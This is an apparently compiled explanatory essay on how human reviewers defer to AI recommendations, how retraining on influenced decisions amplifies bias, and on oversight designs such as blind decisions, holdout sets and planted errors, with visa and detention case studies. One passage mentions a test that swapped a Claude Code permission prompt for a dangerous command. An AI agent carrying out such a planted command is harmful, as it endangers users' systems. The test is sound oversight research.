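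An adviser's early mistakes don't necessarily make people more suspicious of it. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and this made no clear difference to how workers treated the later ones. A worker who misses three mistakes and gets no feedback has no reason to trust the adviser less. Dell'Acqua told his recruiters how accurate each tool was and gave them feedback during practice, and they followed the weaker tool much less often than the better one.

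Personal attitudes also matter. About 1,200 of the workers in the emissions experiment had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a lower opinion of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Their skepticism suited this task because more than half of the figures were wrong. If only one figure in 100 had been wrong, the skeptics would probably have been less accurate than the others because they rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect, perhaps because workers were already trying or the bonus was small.

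Professionals with their own sources of information may be harder to sway. In the Dane County bail hearings, showing the judge a tool's recommendation changed the decision to match it in only about 5.6% of cases. A judge hears from the parties and has handled many such cases, whereas the résumé screeners had a few minutes to consider four similar candidates. The comparison is loose because the studies differ in many other ways, including how often people would have agreed with the advice anyway.

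### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

Agreeing with a model is not a failure in itself, since a good reviewer will usually agree with a model that is usually right. A reviewer who disagrees just to prove her independence will do harm. Deference also came with better work in Anthropic's trial, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. It reports that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 55% in a small group without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst could reasonably accept the agent's preference between two defensible methods to get fewer serious flaws.

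The mistake is to count a deferential reviewer's agreement as additional evidence. Suppose a model is right in 85% of yes-or-no cases and a reviewer working alone is right in 72%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 0.85 × 0.72 = 61.2% of cases, and both are wrong in 0.15 × 0.28 = 4.2%. When they independently agree, the chance that they are right is

61.2 / (61.2 + 4.2) ≈ 94%

If the reviewer instead approves whatever the model recommends, the chance is still 85%. In both situations the file contains a recommendation and a matching signature, but in the second the signature adds no information. An applicant who hears that a person confirmed the decision will probably think it was checked more thoroughly than it was.

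Even when reviewers decide independently, 94% agreement with the model is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems if both make the same mistakes. The underwriters who distrusted freelancers, for example, would share their mistakes with a model trained on their decisions. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation can reveal deference, but not a bias they share with the model.

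Deference can also replace reviewers' random errors with a shared bias, even if they had no bias in common before. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors, while people working without suggestions made more random ones. A second reviewer can often catch a random error, but reviewers who follow the same tool tend to repeat its mistakes.

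The researchers in Anthropic's trial assigned the agents' preferences at random, so the analysts didn't all shift toward the same method. But a model in ordinary use may favor the same method every time. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a false consensus if many teams rely on one model with the same preferences. If 50 analysts working separately deferred to such a model as often as these did, about 43 would choose its preferred method. Most of their reports wouldn't mention the model, so the analysts would appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.

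## What happens when a model is retrained on decisions it influenced

Suppose those 50 analysts all work for one firm, which later trains a new model on their reports. The 43 reports that used the old model's preferred method would count as 43 expert endorsements of it, although many of the analysts chose it only because of the model. The new model would learn to prefer the same method, possibly more strongly. Authority shift and bias transfer can therefore reinforce each other. When reviewers defer to the old model, its bias enters the next set of labels. They also agree with the model more often, which makes it look more accurate and gives managers a reason to rely on it more.

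### A simple model of the loop

A short calculation with invented numbers shows when this loop makes bias worse. A lender has two groups of equally good applicants. Without advice, its reviewers would approve 60% of one group and 50% of the other, so their own gap, *b*, is 10 points. The model's recommendations have a gap of *m* points. Reviewers give the advice a weight *w*, which is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they always follow it. The gap in their final decisions is then a weighted average:

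gap in decisions = *w*·*m* + (1 − *w*)·*b*

Engineers train the next version on these decisions. Training may copy the gap exactly or exaggerate it, so the new model's gap is *a* times the gap in the decisions:

next *m* = *a*·[*w*·*m* + (1 − *w*)·*b*]

If the loop settles, *m* is the same before and after retraining. Solving for it gives

*m* = *a*(1 − *w*)*b* / (1 − *aw*)

Each retraining multiplies the distance from this value by *aw*. If *aw* is below 1, the distance shrinks and the gap settles. Otherwise the gap keeps growing until, in practice, it reaches the maximum of 100 points. The table shows the gap when each retraining exaggerates it by a fifth (*a* = 1.2). The lender trains version 1 on decisions that reviewers made without advice, so that version always has a gap of 12 points.

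| Weight on the advice (*w*) | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 10 | Version 20 | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 19.2 | 26.8 | 37.9 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 21.7 | 39.0 | 100 | At the maximum |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 quadruples the final gap, even if the reviewers' prejudice and the training method stay the same. Weights that high are plausible, since the advice determined roughly 70–80% of choices in the experiments with analysts and résumé screeners. The bail judge in Dane County, however, seems to have deferred much less.

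If training instead copies the gap exactly (*a* = 1), the formula reduces to *m* = *b* for any weight below 1, so the loop always returns to the reviewers' own bias. A higher weight only slows the return. Suppose the first version has a gap of 30 points because an earlier, more prejudiced staff produced its training data, and the current reviewers' own gap is 10 points. If *w* is 0.5, each retraining halves the excess over 10 points. If *w* is 0.9, halving it takes between six and seven retrainings. The loop therefore amplifies bias only if reviewers defer to the model and training exaggerates the gap.

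When both are present, better reviewers may not solve the problem. Suppose the lender replaces its staff with unbiased people, so *b* is 0. Each retraining then multiplies the model's gap by *aw*. With *a* = 1.2 and *w* = 0.8, *aw* is 0.96, and the gap takes 17 retrainings to halve. With *w* = 0.9, *aw* is 1.08, and the gap grows by 8% with each version.

The usual test of a model, agreement with recorded decisions, would understate the problem. When *w* is 0.8, the model's gap settles at 60 points and the gap in decisions at 50, so a manager who compares them finds a difference of only 10 points. If the reviewers decided without seeing the model's output, their gap would be 10 points, and the manager would find a difference of 50.

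### How a small bias becomes a large one

The calculation treats *a*, *b* and *w* as fixed, but experiments suggest that all three can change. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examines how a model exaggerates people's bias and how people then learn from the model.

Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on the 5,000 answers, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new sets. The bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15, which corresponds to an *a* of about 5.

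To find out why, Glickman and Sharot trained the same kind of model on other labels.

| Labels used in training | Bias in the labels | Bias in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers, 63% of them correct | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, 53% of them "sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

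How much the model exaggerated the bias depended on how noisy the labels were. When labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so the model is most accurate if it always answers "sad", which is right 53% of the time. The faces predict the labels much better when nearly all the labels are correct, and the bias then adds little accuracy. The participants' answers fell between these extremes.

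Averaging out the noise in approvers' decisions can therefore do harm. If approvers are inconsistent but lean slightly in one direction, a model that must answer yes or no can turn that lean into a firm rule. A model that reports an accurate probability, such as 53%, would preserve the lean without exaggerating it, as a reward model does. But a lender that uses a single cutoff to turn those probabilities into approvals could bring the exaggeration back.

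Glickman and Sharot next asked a new group of 50 people to do the task. Working alone, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then completed 300 rounds in which they gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and could change their own. When the model disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time.

Participants' initial answers, which they gave before seeing the model's answer, also shifted from 51% "sad" in the first block of rounds to 61% in the last. The participants had learned the model's bias and were applying it to faces before receiving any advice on them. In the simple model, this would mean that *b* rises as reviewers gain experience with the system. It also means that a blind decision isn't fully independent if the reviewer has spent months working with the model.

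People who saw other people's answers instead of the model's did not become noticeably more biased, and they changed their answers in only 11% of the rounds where the other person disagreed. Believing that advice came from an AI had its own effect, since participants who saw the model's answers but thought they came from a person reached only 55% in the last block.

The researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. Participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

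People can learn good habits from a model in the same way. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were traveling to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points raised participants' estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both.

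Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the model on the second group's answers, so their experiments could not show whether the bias would have kept growing. They also don't know how long people retain a bias they have learned from a model. Looking at some faces for half a second is also very different from reading a loan file.

A second round would probably have exaggerated the bias less, because people who follow a model give more predictable answers. In the extreme case of random labels, the first model always answers "sad". If people gave its advice a weight of 0.8, they would answer "sad" in 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 53%, or about 91%, of cases. A model trained on those answers would still always answer "sad". The bias couldn't grow, but it would be much harder to remove, because 91% of the labels would be "sad" instead of 53%.

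### When people improve on the model

A retraining loop can also improve decisions. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, analyze a company that cannot check which decisions are right. A hospital group, for example, may have its doctors' diagnoses but no affordable way to confirm them all. The company trains each new model on the decisions people made with the previous model's help. In their theory, the researchers assume that the new model performs exactly as well as those decisions.

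Whether retraining makes the model better or worse depends on whether people using the model do better than the model alone. If a model is right in 70% of cases and doctors who use it are right in 80%, the next model will be right in 80%. Doctors using that model may be right in 85%, and so on until they can no longer improve on the model. If the doctors make the model's diagnoses worse, each version will be worse than the last. In either case, the loop eventually reaches a stable point where people using the model do as well as the model alone.

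A loop may have several stable points, and the quality of the first model can determine which one the loop reaches. The company judges the model by comparing it with the doctors' decisions, but the two match at any stable point, so the company can't tell a good stable point from a bad one.

Sühr and colleagues used a puzzle with a known best answer to estimate how people respond to models of different quality. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to pack the most valuable selection that stayed under a weight limit. The analysis covers 1,289 people, who each solved ten puzzles. Some worked alone, while others saw a suggested solution from one of six models. On average, the weakest model's suggestions achieved 72% of the maximum value and the strongest model's achieved 92%.

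| | Value of the model's suggestion | Value of the participants' solution |
|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 90.9% |
| Weakest model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Strongest model | 92% | 92.6% |

Participants greatly improved on the weakest model's solutions but barely improved on the strongest model's. A company that started with the weakest model would record solutions worth about 89% of the maximum, train a better model on them, and repeat the process. Sühr and colleagues estimate that its solutions would eventually be worth around 92% of the maximum.

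The table also shows that participants deferred little to the suggestions. The strongest model's suggestions were 20 points better than the weakest model's, but participants' solutions were only about 3 points better, which implies a *w* of roughly 0.16. With a weight that low and exact copying, the simple model predicts that performance will quickly return to about the level people reach alone. The estimated stable point is only about one point above the 90.9% that participants achieved alone.

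The 92% figure is an extrapolation, because the researchers didn't run any retraining rounds. They also trained their six models on the best solutions to the puzzles rather than on participants' answers, and models that learn from people may make different mistakes. Unlike a loan officer, participants could see the value of both their own solution and the model's on the screen, which made the puzzle unusually easy to check. They still sometimes submitted the worse solution.

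The theory also describes only average quality. A lender's decisions could become more accurate overall while the gap between two groups widened. Sühr and colleagues leave open whether a loop has fair stable points.

### The UK's visa streaming tool

Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a program called the streaming tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red, from lowest to highest risk. An official then decided whether to grant the visa. David Bolt (2017), the UK's independent inspector of borders and immigration, reports in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* that the tool asked yes-or-no questions about each applicant. The Home Office regularly updated the tool with feedback from the officials who decided cases and with data on immigration abuses.

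The table shows visitor visa decisions at the Croydon office in January and February 2017 and the number of decisions managers expected each official to make per day.

| Rating | Applications | Refused | Expected decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 |

The office's procedures favored decisions that agreed with the rating. Quality checks concentrated on decisions that went against it, such as granting a red application, and managers generally didn't have to review decisions that matched it. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. Bolt warned of a risk that the program would become a "de facto decision-making tool". Officials still granted almost half of the red applications, however, and the higher refusal rate for red applications doesn't prove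 that the rating influenced officials, because those applications may have been weaker.

The retraining loop concerned nationality. *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020) explains that applicants from a list of "suspect" nationalities automatically received a red rating. The Home Office could list a nationality if it associated that nationality with many "adverse events", which included overstaying a visa, working without permission and being refused a visa. Refusals could therefore help keep a nationality on the list, and the resulting red ratings could lead to more refusals.

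An invented example shows how such a rule could keep a nationality on the list. Suppose 1,000 people of one nationality apply each year, the Home Office lists any nationality with more than 200 refusals, and the rating alone causes the difference between Croydon's refusal rates for red and green applications. If the nationality is on the list, officials refuse 514 of the applicants and it stays on. If it is not on the list at first and its applicants are rated green, officials refuse 36 and it stays off. Either result would continue indefinitely, and each year's records would seem to confirm that the rating was right.

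The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court in 2020 with support from Foxglove, which campaigns on the use of technology. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an announcement by the charity's barristers, summarizes its argument that the tool discriminated by race, encouraged officials to look for evidence that supported the rating, and was irrational because of the feedback loop.

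The Home Office withdrew the tool on August 7, 2020, before a court could hear the case. It promised a redesign that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, but denied that the tool was discriminatory. It had acknowledged in letters to Foxglove that the tool used nationality as one of its factors.

The rule that counted refusals as adverse events is on record, as are the higher refusal rates for red applications, but the claim that this rule kept particular nationalities on the list remains an allegation. Testing it would require the list's history and a breakdown of the adverse events for each nationality, but Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* describes the list as secret. According to UK Human Rights Blog, Foxglove also cited Bolt as stating that the program had already become a de facto decision-making tool, though his report warned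 only that it might become one.

### When officers' overrides come first

Approvers can also influence the tool. Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide to help decide whom to detain during deportation proceedings. It rates a person's flight risk and danger to the public, then recommends what to do. Supervisors make the final decision and can override the recommendation if they give a reason. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, explain that the Obama administration intended the tool to nudge officers towards less punitive decisions.

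ICE judged its risk assessment tool by how often officers overrode it, so the tool's designers had an incentive to match the officers' preferences. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the scoring rules through freedom-of-information requests and a lawsuit. They found that the agency had changed scores and thresholds to reduce overrides, so that some characteristics once treated as low risk now counted as moderate risk. The tool also recommended release or bond in fewer situations and left more decisions to supervisors. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* cites a government review in which the override rate fell from nearly 22% in the first year to 7.6% after changes in 2014.

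These changes tended to make the tool harsher, because officers objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones. Similarly, in the simple model, when *a* is 1 and the first version is less biased than its reviewers, each update brings it closer to them. A tool meant to correct people's decisions will gradually stop correcting them if its designers treat every disagreement as the tool's mistake.

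ICE made the most drastic change in June 2017, when it removed the tool's ability to recommend release for anyone. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) examined records from the agency's New York office. For people the tool rated a low risk to public safety, supervisors overrode about 15% of its recommendations in February 2017 and almost 40% in May. The override rate fell quickly after the new version arrived in June.

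Koulish and Evans conclude that officers had "trained" the algorithm through their overrides. The timing fits, but enforcement policy had also changed. President Trump issued an executive order on immigration in January, and in February the Secretary of Homeland Security instructed officers to treat all immigration violations alike, regardless of risk. That policy could have caused both the overrides and the new version of the algorithm. The official explanation, quoted in Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*, was that the change aligned the agency's processes with an executive order, with no mention of overrides.

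The evidence that the new version then affected officers is stronger. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of the change to separate its effect from slower trends. Removing the release recommendation cut actual releases from about 10% of all decisions to about 5%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice. If the earlier overrides contributed to the new version, supervisors who favored detention also influenced cases that their colleagues would have decided differently.

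Supervisors in New York had fewer recommendations to reject because the tool no longer recommended release, even for people it rated as low risk. The resulting drop in the override rate would have looked like an improvement by ICE's own measure.

### Following a system through several versions

Very little field data follows a system through several rounds of retraining on decisions it influenced. Koulish and Calvo's records come fairly close, covering 1.4 million cases and 19 versions of the detention tool between 2012 and 2016. But officials edited those versions by hand, sometimes to reflect new enforcement priorities, so we can't tell from the records how much bias automatic retraining would have added.

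The records show that reviewers' willingness to follow a tool can change while the tool stays the same. Under one version of the tool, the share of cases in which officers objected fell from 30% to just over 15% in the year after the 2012 election. As the 2016 election approached, it rose from about 4% to almost 14%. An estimate of *w* from one year may therefore be inaccurate for the next.

Outcome labels can also create a feedback loop. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system that starts out unbiased. Each positive decision raises the probability of a positive outcome by 20%, and each negative decision lowers it by the same amount. As the system retrains on these outcomes, its predictions drift away from users' real interests, until the error settles at about 0.2 for one group and −0.2 for the other. A lender could cause a similar drift by charging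 higher interest to borrowers its model rates as risky, since larger payments make default more likely.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that the whole cycle already happens with language models, whose biased outputs shape people's decisions, and the results enter the text and feedback used to train the next model. This is plausible because experiments support the individual steps, but they don't show how large the combined effect is after five or ten versions.

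Some recent experiments suggest that people can also limit a feedback loop. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study in which stories lost diversity as AI-only groups revised them, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarized in mixed networks. Neither study concerns approvals, but both results are consistent with the simple model, in which reviewers limit the gap by continuing to contribute their own judgments.

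An organization could measure its own loop by recording three gaps for each version: the gap in the model's recommendations, the gap in the final decisions, and the gap in blind decisions on comparable cases. The weight on the advice is then

*w* = (gap in final decisions − gap in blind decisions) / (gap in recommendations − gap in blind decisions)

With gaps of 50, 10 and 60 points, *w* is 40/50, or 0.8. Dividing the next version's gap by the gap in the final decisions gives *a*. Ideally, the blind decisions should come from people who have never worked with the model, because participants in Glickman and Sharot's study carried a model's bias into answers they gave before seeing its advice. The records Earnest agreed to keep would let it estimate *a* for any groups it can identify, but it would need blind decisions to work out *w*.

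## Oversight designs and how well they work

A lender in Earnest's position could hide the model's recommendation from its reviewers in a random share of cases to obtain blind decisions. It could also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, send people only the difficult cases, or have outsiders audit the results. Researchers have tested only some of these designs, and a design that keeps the training data clean may not improve the decision being reviewed.

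### Recording who saw the advice

The easiest safeguard is to record, with each decision, whether the reviewer saw the model's recommendation before deciding. Without this record, engineers can't tell whether the reviewer used their own judgment or repeated the model's.

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or housing affordability. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it.

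Workers who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key for testing language models, the same models scored significantly higher. Workers felt more confident with suggestions, but the suggestions didn't save time. In the New York data, workers spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though they may have spent some of the extra time rating the suggestions.

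A company that tests a model against decisions its reviewers made with the model's help will overestimate how well the model performs. If the company records which decisions those were, it can leave them out of the test. But if reviewers see a recommendation in every case, it will have no decisions left to test the model against.

### Hiding the advice in a random share of cases

Suppose the lender's software hides the recommendation in a random share *q* of cases. The advice has no weight in those cases, so its average weight across all the training records falls from *w* to *w*(1 − *q*). The gap at which the retraining loop settles becomes

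*m* = *a*(1 − *w*(1 − *q*))*b* / (1 − *aw*(1 − *q*))

In the earlier example, the reviewers' own gap was 10 points, each retraining exaggerated the gap by a fifth, and *w* was 0.8. If a quarter of decisions are blind, the average weight falls to 0.6, and the model's gap settles at about 17 points instead of 60 (1.2 × 0.4 × 10 / (1 − 0.72)).

| Share of blind decisions | Final gap if *w* = 0.8 | Final gap if *w* = 0.9 |
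|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | At the maximum |
| 5% | 33 | At the maximum |
| 10% | 25 | 81 |
| 25% | 17 | 21 |
| 50% | 14 | 14 |
| All | 12 | 12 |

Making one decision in ten blind achieves most of the possible reduction in the gap when *w* is 0.8, but barely keeps the gap from growing indefinitely when *w* is 0.9. A lender that doesn't yet know *w* should therefore start with a large share of blind decisions and reduce that share after using those cases to estimate *w*.

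Engineers could also train on the blind decisions alone. The gap would then be 12 points for any value of *w*, but they would discard most of their records. Neither approach gets the gap below 12 points, because the blind decisions still reflect the reviewers' own bias.

The closest research concerns medical risk scores. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. A score calculated early in pregnancy helps doctors decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. If engineers retrain the score on the outcomes, women with high scores will look safer than they were, because aspirin protected many of them. The new score could lead doctors to leave similar women untreated.

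The proposed solution is a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat them following normal best practice, and engineers train the next version on the patients' outcomes. Women who received a score but no aspirin can't serve as the holdout set, because the score helped determine who didn't get aspirin.

Patients in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, so the set shouldn't be larger than necessary. A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each held-out patient loses 1 point of benefit, and each of the *N* patients who get a score loses 2/√*n* points because a score trained on only *n* cases is imperfect. The total loss is about

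*n* + 2*N*/√*n*

which is lowest when *n* = *N*^(2/3). A hospital group with 10,000 patients would hold out about 464 of them, or 4.6%, and one with 100,000 would hold out about 2,150, or 2.2%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove under more general assumptions that the total loss needn't grow faster than *N*^(2/3), so the burden per patient shrinks as the population grows.

They also argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice, because an inaccurate score then harms the whole population. This is persuasive for a score that clearly helps patients. It is less obvious that loan applicants in the blind group are worse off, since those whom the model would have unfairly marked down benefit from being there. The evidence for holdout sets consists of proofs and numerical examples, so it doesn't show how doctors or loan officers would behave when the score is missing from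 some of their files.

A company can get a blind decision in every case by having reviewers answer before they see the recommendation, then letting them revise. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labeled texts in several languages for clues about the speaker, used this order to keep its annotators' judgments independent. The model could still help afterwards by identifying clues the annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that something didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was probably a vegetarian.

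Having reviewers decide before they see the model's answer takes more time, since they consider many cases twice. Their first answers may also lose their independence. Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered before seeing the model's answer, and over 300 rounds their first answers drifted towards its bias. A lender that relies on first answers should occasionally compare them with the decisions of people who have never used the model.

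### Learning from experts only where they agree

Engineers sometimes need approvers' decisions because outcome labels leave too much out. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-abuse hotline decide which calls a social worker should investigate. The county trained a model to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years, but a child can be in danger without needing to be removed.

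De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose learning from the experts' decisions where the experts agree and from outcomes everywhere else. Most organizations record only one expert's decision per case, so agreement has to be estimated:

1. Train a model on the experts' decisions and find the cases where it predicts one decision with at least 95% confidence.
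2. For each of these cases, estimate how the prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. If a few people drive the prediction, drop the case, because it may reflect only their habits.
3. Use the experts' decision as the label in the cases that remain and the outcome as the label in all others, then train the final model on the mixture.

The method also helps with selective labels. If experts always reject a certain kind of case, no outcomes exist for it, but the model can learn from the experts' agreement.

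De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the mixed labels on 46,544 hotline calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its model. A model trained only on removals tended to miss calls where the social worker later confirmed the allegations or offered the family services. A model trained only on the hotline workers' decisions found more of these calls but was much worse at predicting removals. The model trained on mixed labels did well on all three measures. The choice of labels made little difference to the racial makeup of the calls ranked as most urgent. In the top quarter, 50% of calls involved a Black child with mixed labels, compared with 49% for the model trained on removals and 52% for the one trained on decisions.

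In a separate test, the researchers looked for the point where the method fails. Using real emergency-room records, they simulated 20 experts who decided which patients needed priority, and gave some or all of them a bias against women. The table shows each model's ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Simulated bias | Trained on outcomes | Trained on decisions | Trained on mixed labels |
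|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All the experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees nearly all the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
| All the experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

A prejudice that affects 80% of decisions does no damage because it is below the 95% the method requires. But if every expert rejects every woman, the method counts the prejudice as expertise, and the model becomes much worse than it would be without the experts' input. The underwriters who rejected all 20 freelancers who had changed clients would cause the same failure.

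De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that engineers check how much the gap in selection rates between two groups changes when they switch from outcome labels to mixed ones. In the failed simulation, the gap changed by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 in the others. A large change is a warning sign that should prompt someone who knows the field to look at the cases. It doesn't prove bias, since the outcome labels may have been the unfair ones.

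The method would be much less safe if reviewers deferred to a model, because reviewers who all follow the same model appear to agree with one another. This was not a problem in the hotline records because no model was in use yet. An organization that already uses a model should apply the method only to decisions that reviewers made without seeing the model's output.

### Committing to a view before seeing the advice

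Many people recommend asking for the reviewer's answer before showing the system's suggestion, because they expect this to improve the final decision. A doctor who has already formed her own opinion should be better at noticing a bad suggestion. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, published in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

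The 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heartbeats as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system on each one. The paper calls them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers said that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and 0% for the last ten. Half the participants saw the recommendation before the recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

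Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants who wrote down their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation did no better overall than those who saw the recommendation first, and in the last block they did worse (52% correct against 65%). The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so the participants who wrote down their own view first ended up agreeing with the AI on 48% of recordings.

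The reversal may be due to chance. With 24 people in each group, the 12.5-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points. But there was no sign in the trial of the benefit the researchers had predicted.

They tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves more than the machine. The accuracy of participants' first answers stayed stable, but their confidence in those answers fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Someone who has just been told that a system is 96% accurate may take repeated disagreement as a sign that their own hearing is at fault. Only 12.5% of participants said unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

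Real failures are usually less extreme, and doctors normally know more about a patient than they can learn from one recording. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so they can't say how much of the final drop came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatch.

The result supports blind decisions as a source of training data, although it may seem to count against them. Participants who committed first gave two answers per recording, and their final answers got worse as the AI did, while their first answers did not. If a hospital trained its next system on the final answers from the last block, almost half of its labels would be wrong. Labels taken from the first answers would be about as good as before the malfunction.

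The first answers could also have exposed the malfunction. Suppose doctors working alone are right 75% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree on 70% of recordings (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). If the AI were always wrong, agreement would fall to 25%, a drop that a hospital could detect within a few dozen cases. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers may be better able to notice a failing system than a doctor under time pressure would be, because they can monitor patterns across many patients.

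### Planting errors to test reviewers

To check whether reviewers catch mistakes, Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that companies add known errors to the cases reviewers see and measure how many they catch. Anthropic used the same idea in a test of Claude Code, replacing a harmless permission prompt with a dangerous command. Neely also proposes setting thresholds at which the machine must hand a case over to a person.

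Medical researchers have planted errors too. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases with an AI's suggestions available. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Physicians with accurate suggestions throughout averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed suggestions in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. One suggestion cited a test result the physicians had never received. Since everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't fully protect physicians from the effects of flawed suggestions.

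Bihorac also cites a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians. Their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help.

These studies establish that planted errors can measure a reviewer's vigilance, but not that reviewers become more vigilant when they know to expect them. The measurement is fairly rough unless the company plants many errors. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 74%.

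The company also has to include correct recommendations in the test, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. It must also remove the planted cases from the records before the next training run. Most importantly, it can plant only the mistakes it has thought of. A lender that doesn't realize its underwriters distrust freelancers won't plant a recommendation that unfairly rejects one, and if it did, the same underwriters would probably approve it. Pairs of files that differ in a single detail, like the ones Collier saw at St George's, are better for finding a shared bias.

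### Passing the difficult cases to people

Reviewers would have more time for each case if they saw fewer of them. In a design called learning to defer, the model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* supports the basic idea. The paper examines two programs that estimate how well a heart is pumping. The programs tended to give normal-looking values for poor images, even if the patient's heart was weak. Their estimates improved when a filter set aside the scans most likely to produce errors.

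That result concerns the cases the programs kept. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examines how the deferred cases affect the people who receive them. The researchers first tested three common methods of choosing which cases to defer. In one set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. Systems that deferred about 10% of all images deferred 38–48% of the images in that class. In two other datasets, the researchers removed examples of one class from the training data. That class then made up around 90% of the deferred cases under most methods, compared with roughly half before.

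Models are less confident about what they have rarely seen, so some imbalance is reasonable. To test whether it affects people's judgment, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 online participants to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth ones. One group saw equal numbers of each, while the other two saw a 90–10 split in one direction or the other.

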